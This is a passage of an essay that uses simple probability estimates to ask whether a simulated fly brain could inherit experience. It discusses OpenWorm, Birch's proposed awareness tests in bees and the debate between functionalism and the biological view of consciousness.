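People who build virtual flies are often more interested in whether a computer can have experience. For a model to inherit experience from the fly, flies must feel ($F$), the model must reproduce what matters ($R$), and doing so in a computer must be enough ($C$). With illustrative probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the chance is

$$P(F) \times P(R \mid F) \times P(C \mid F, R) = 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.02.$$

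Now the model walks, grooms and feeds convincingly. Suppose a good copy would do this with probability 0.9. A bad copy might do it with probability 0.8, since with a trained decoder even a worm's wiring can walk like a fly. The second probability becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 0.22,$$

and the product becomes $0.2 \times 0.22 \times 0.5 = 0.022$. A demonstration that impressed millions of people should therefore move this estimate by about a fifth of one percentage point.

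Better tests would move it further. If modelers used fair controls and compared the model's activity with recordings from living flies, a bad copy might pass with a probability of only 0.1. Passing would then raise the second probability to 0.69 and the product to 0.069. But even a model that everyone accepted as a perfect copy would raise the second probability only to 1, and the product to

$$0.2 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.1.$$

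Improving the model's accuracy cannot raise the estimate above 0.1. That would require better evidence that flies feel or that computers can feel.

The third probability doesn't move at all. A functionalist expects an accurate copy of a fly to walk, because the copy carries out the computations that control walking. Someone who holds the biological view expects it to walk for the same reason, and only denies that it feels anything. In symbols,

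$$P(B \mid C) = P(B \mid \text{not } C),$$

so seeing the behavior leaves the probability at 0.5. The same is true of wound-tending, play or any other behavior in the table. A more impressive behavior could help to show that the model is a good copy, but not that a good copy in a computer would feel.

### Why a fly without experience couldn't settle the dispute

Suppose that flies feel nothing and that someone builds a perfect copy of one. Functionalists would expect the copy to feel nothing, because the computations it shares with the fly don't produce experience. People who hold the biological view would also expect it to feel nothing, so an unfeeling copy would be consistent with both views.

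Unless we know whether flies have experience, a successful copy of a fly can't show whether computation is enough for experience. Even if the copy obviously feels nothing, as a critic might claim, that may be simply because the fly felt nothing. Nor would the copy's success show that a mind is just a program, as an enthusiast might conclude. If the fly had no experience, the copy reproduced only a control system for a small body, which even the strictest defender of the biological view agrees computers can do.

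Functionalists and their opponents disagree about an exact copy of a fly only if flies feel. In that case, functionalists would expect the copy to feel too, and their opponents would not. But the copy would walk, feed and groom the same way whether or not it had experiences, so nobody could tell whether it did.

A fly is a poor test of whether a copied brain has experiences, for two reasons. The original fly may have no experiences to reproduce, and if it does, observers can't check whether the copy has them too. The first problem doesn't arise with a person, because we know that people have experiences. Success with a fly may show that engineers are getting better at copying brains, but it gives little reason to think that an uploaded person would feel anything.

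### The worm that came first

Modelers faced a similar situation earlier with the worm *C. elegans*. In 2011, 25 years after biologists published its wiring diagram, the OpenWorm project began trying to recreate the worm in software. Someone loaded a version of the model into a Lego robot, which then behaved somewhat like a worm. According to the blog post *The edge of sentience in AI*, the possibility of sentient AI began to seem real to Birch when he learned about the robot.

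OpenWorm is still unfinished after 15 years, even though the worm it aims to simulate seems like an easy target. Cogburn notes in *The Simulation That Failed* that the worm has only about 7,000 synapses and that every hermaphrodite has the same layout. Cogburn argues that researchers should have been able to simulate this worm if a map of the structure were enough to recover the function.

Cogburn's verdict is a little too strong. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues published a model that simulates the worm's brain, body and surroundings together, and the digital sphinx used the same method to set the strength of the worm's connections. But Cogburn is right that the wiring diagram didn't make the worm easy to simulate. He points out, for example, that the worm adjusts its movement when hungry and enters a dormant state under stress. Both behaviors depend on the animal's internal state, which is missing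 from the fly's wiring diagram too. The fly also has several hundred times as many neurons to model.

Cogburn also calls the worm the ideal case for a "reductionist theory of mind", which suggests that a failed simulation would count against the theory. Functionalists needn't accept this, because they don't claim that a wiring diagram reveals which computations produce experience. A failed worm model is evidence that the model leaves something out, so it lowers $P(R \mid F)$ but doesn't change the third probability.

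What if OpenWorm succeeded completely? Cogburn thinks the worm probably isn't conscious, Klein and Barron deny that it has experience, and Birch regards it as an investigation priority rather than a sentience candidate. Someone who gave the worm a 0.02 chance of feeling would give a perfect copy at most

$$0.02 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.01.$$

Few people would expect a finished worm model to settle whether computers can feel, and a finished fly model wouldn't settle it either. But more researchers take seriously the idea that flies have experiences than that worms do, so there is a greater chance that a fly has experiences for a model to reproduce.

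A complete worm model could still help test the criteria for pain. *The conscious nematode* reports that morphine changes how quickly worms respond to heat, and that the effect depends on the dose. One sign of pain that researchers look for in insects is that a drug changes their response to harm. If a model traced the whole effect in worms to a few receptors on a few neurons, someone confident that worms feel nothing would have reason to give that sign less weight in flies, but someone who thinks worms might feel something would not.

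### What a stronger test would need

A better test of whether flies feel would use behavior that is much less likely without experience. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch proposes to identify such behavior by first studying people, who can say what they experienced. He would look for abilities that people have when aware of a stimulus but lose, or find much harder to use, when they perceive it without awareness.

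Clark and Squire found one such ability by playing people a tone and, after a short gap, blowing a puff of air at their eyes. People learned to blink at the right moment only if they had noticed how the tone and the puff were related. When the tone and the puff overlapped, people learned to blink even if distraction had kept them from noticing the relationship. Travers and colleagues found another with arrows that predicted where a target would appear on a screen. When the experimenters reversed the relationship, people adapted within 100 trials if they consciously saw the arrows, but not if the arrows were hidden from awareness. Learning that links two senses, such as smell and sight, may also depend on awareness, but the evidence is mixed.

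Finding one of these abilities in an insect wouldn't be enough, because a critic could say insects do it without experience. Birch wants researchers to look for several and then try to switch them off together. In people, experimenters can often hide an image from awareness by flashing another one immediately after it, a technique called masking. Suppose masking a stimulus removed all of these abilities in a bee at once but left simpler learning intact. Birch thinks experience would then be the best explanation, because it is hard to see why unrelated abilities would otherwise fail together in the same pattern as in people.

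Bees show some of the abilities. They can reverse a learned link between a color and nectar in fewer than 100 trials. When bumblebees get a second drop of sugar 6, 12 or 36 seconds after the first, they wait longer to extend the proboscis at the longer delays. Honeybees can connect an odor with sugar that arrives about five seconds later, but there is no evidence that they learn the length of the gap, and in people learning the length depends on awareness. As of Birch's 2020 paper, nobody had tested whether masking affects any of these abilities in bees.

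Birch disagrees with Klein and Barron about how much such results could show. He thinks the right pattern of abilities would be evidence of experience even if nobody knew which neurons produced it, although he agrees that knowing the mechanism would help. A fly model could reveal that mechanism. If the abilities arose from the measured wiring without training, modelers could mask a simulated stimulus and see which abilities failed. They might find that a single process supports all of them, and then silence the corresponding neurons in living flies to check. Or they might find that masking only weakens the signal to several separate circuits. The abilities would then fail together without depending on a shared process, and the pattern would be weaker evidence of experience.

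A successful test of this kind could raise the first two probabilities, but it wouldn't show whether a computer copy feels. McClelland says no empirical evidence supports computational functionalism, and that it isn't clear what kind of evidence could. He says much the same about the biological view. Birch's pattern wouldn't help decide between the two views, because it links bees to people, and both are alive.

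Experiments on people could at least test the looser forms of functionalism, such as the view that a global workspace is enough for experience. If researchers disturbed the brain's electrical rhythms while the workspace kept working, and people reported that their experience had faded, that would count against this view. If people noticed no change however the rhythms were disturbed, Godfrey-Smith would have less reason to think the rhythms matter for experience.

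No experiment of this kind could refute the strictest functionalists, who want a copy to match every relevant step. The brain's signaling produces a person's reports, so an experiment that left all of the signaling unchanged would leave the reports unchanged too, even if the experience changed. McClelland sees no sign of a breakthrough that would get around this kind of problem, but he doesn't rule one out, because other scientific questions seemed unanswerable until someone answered them.
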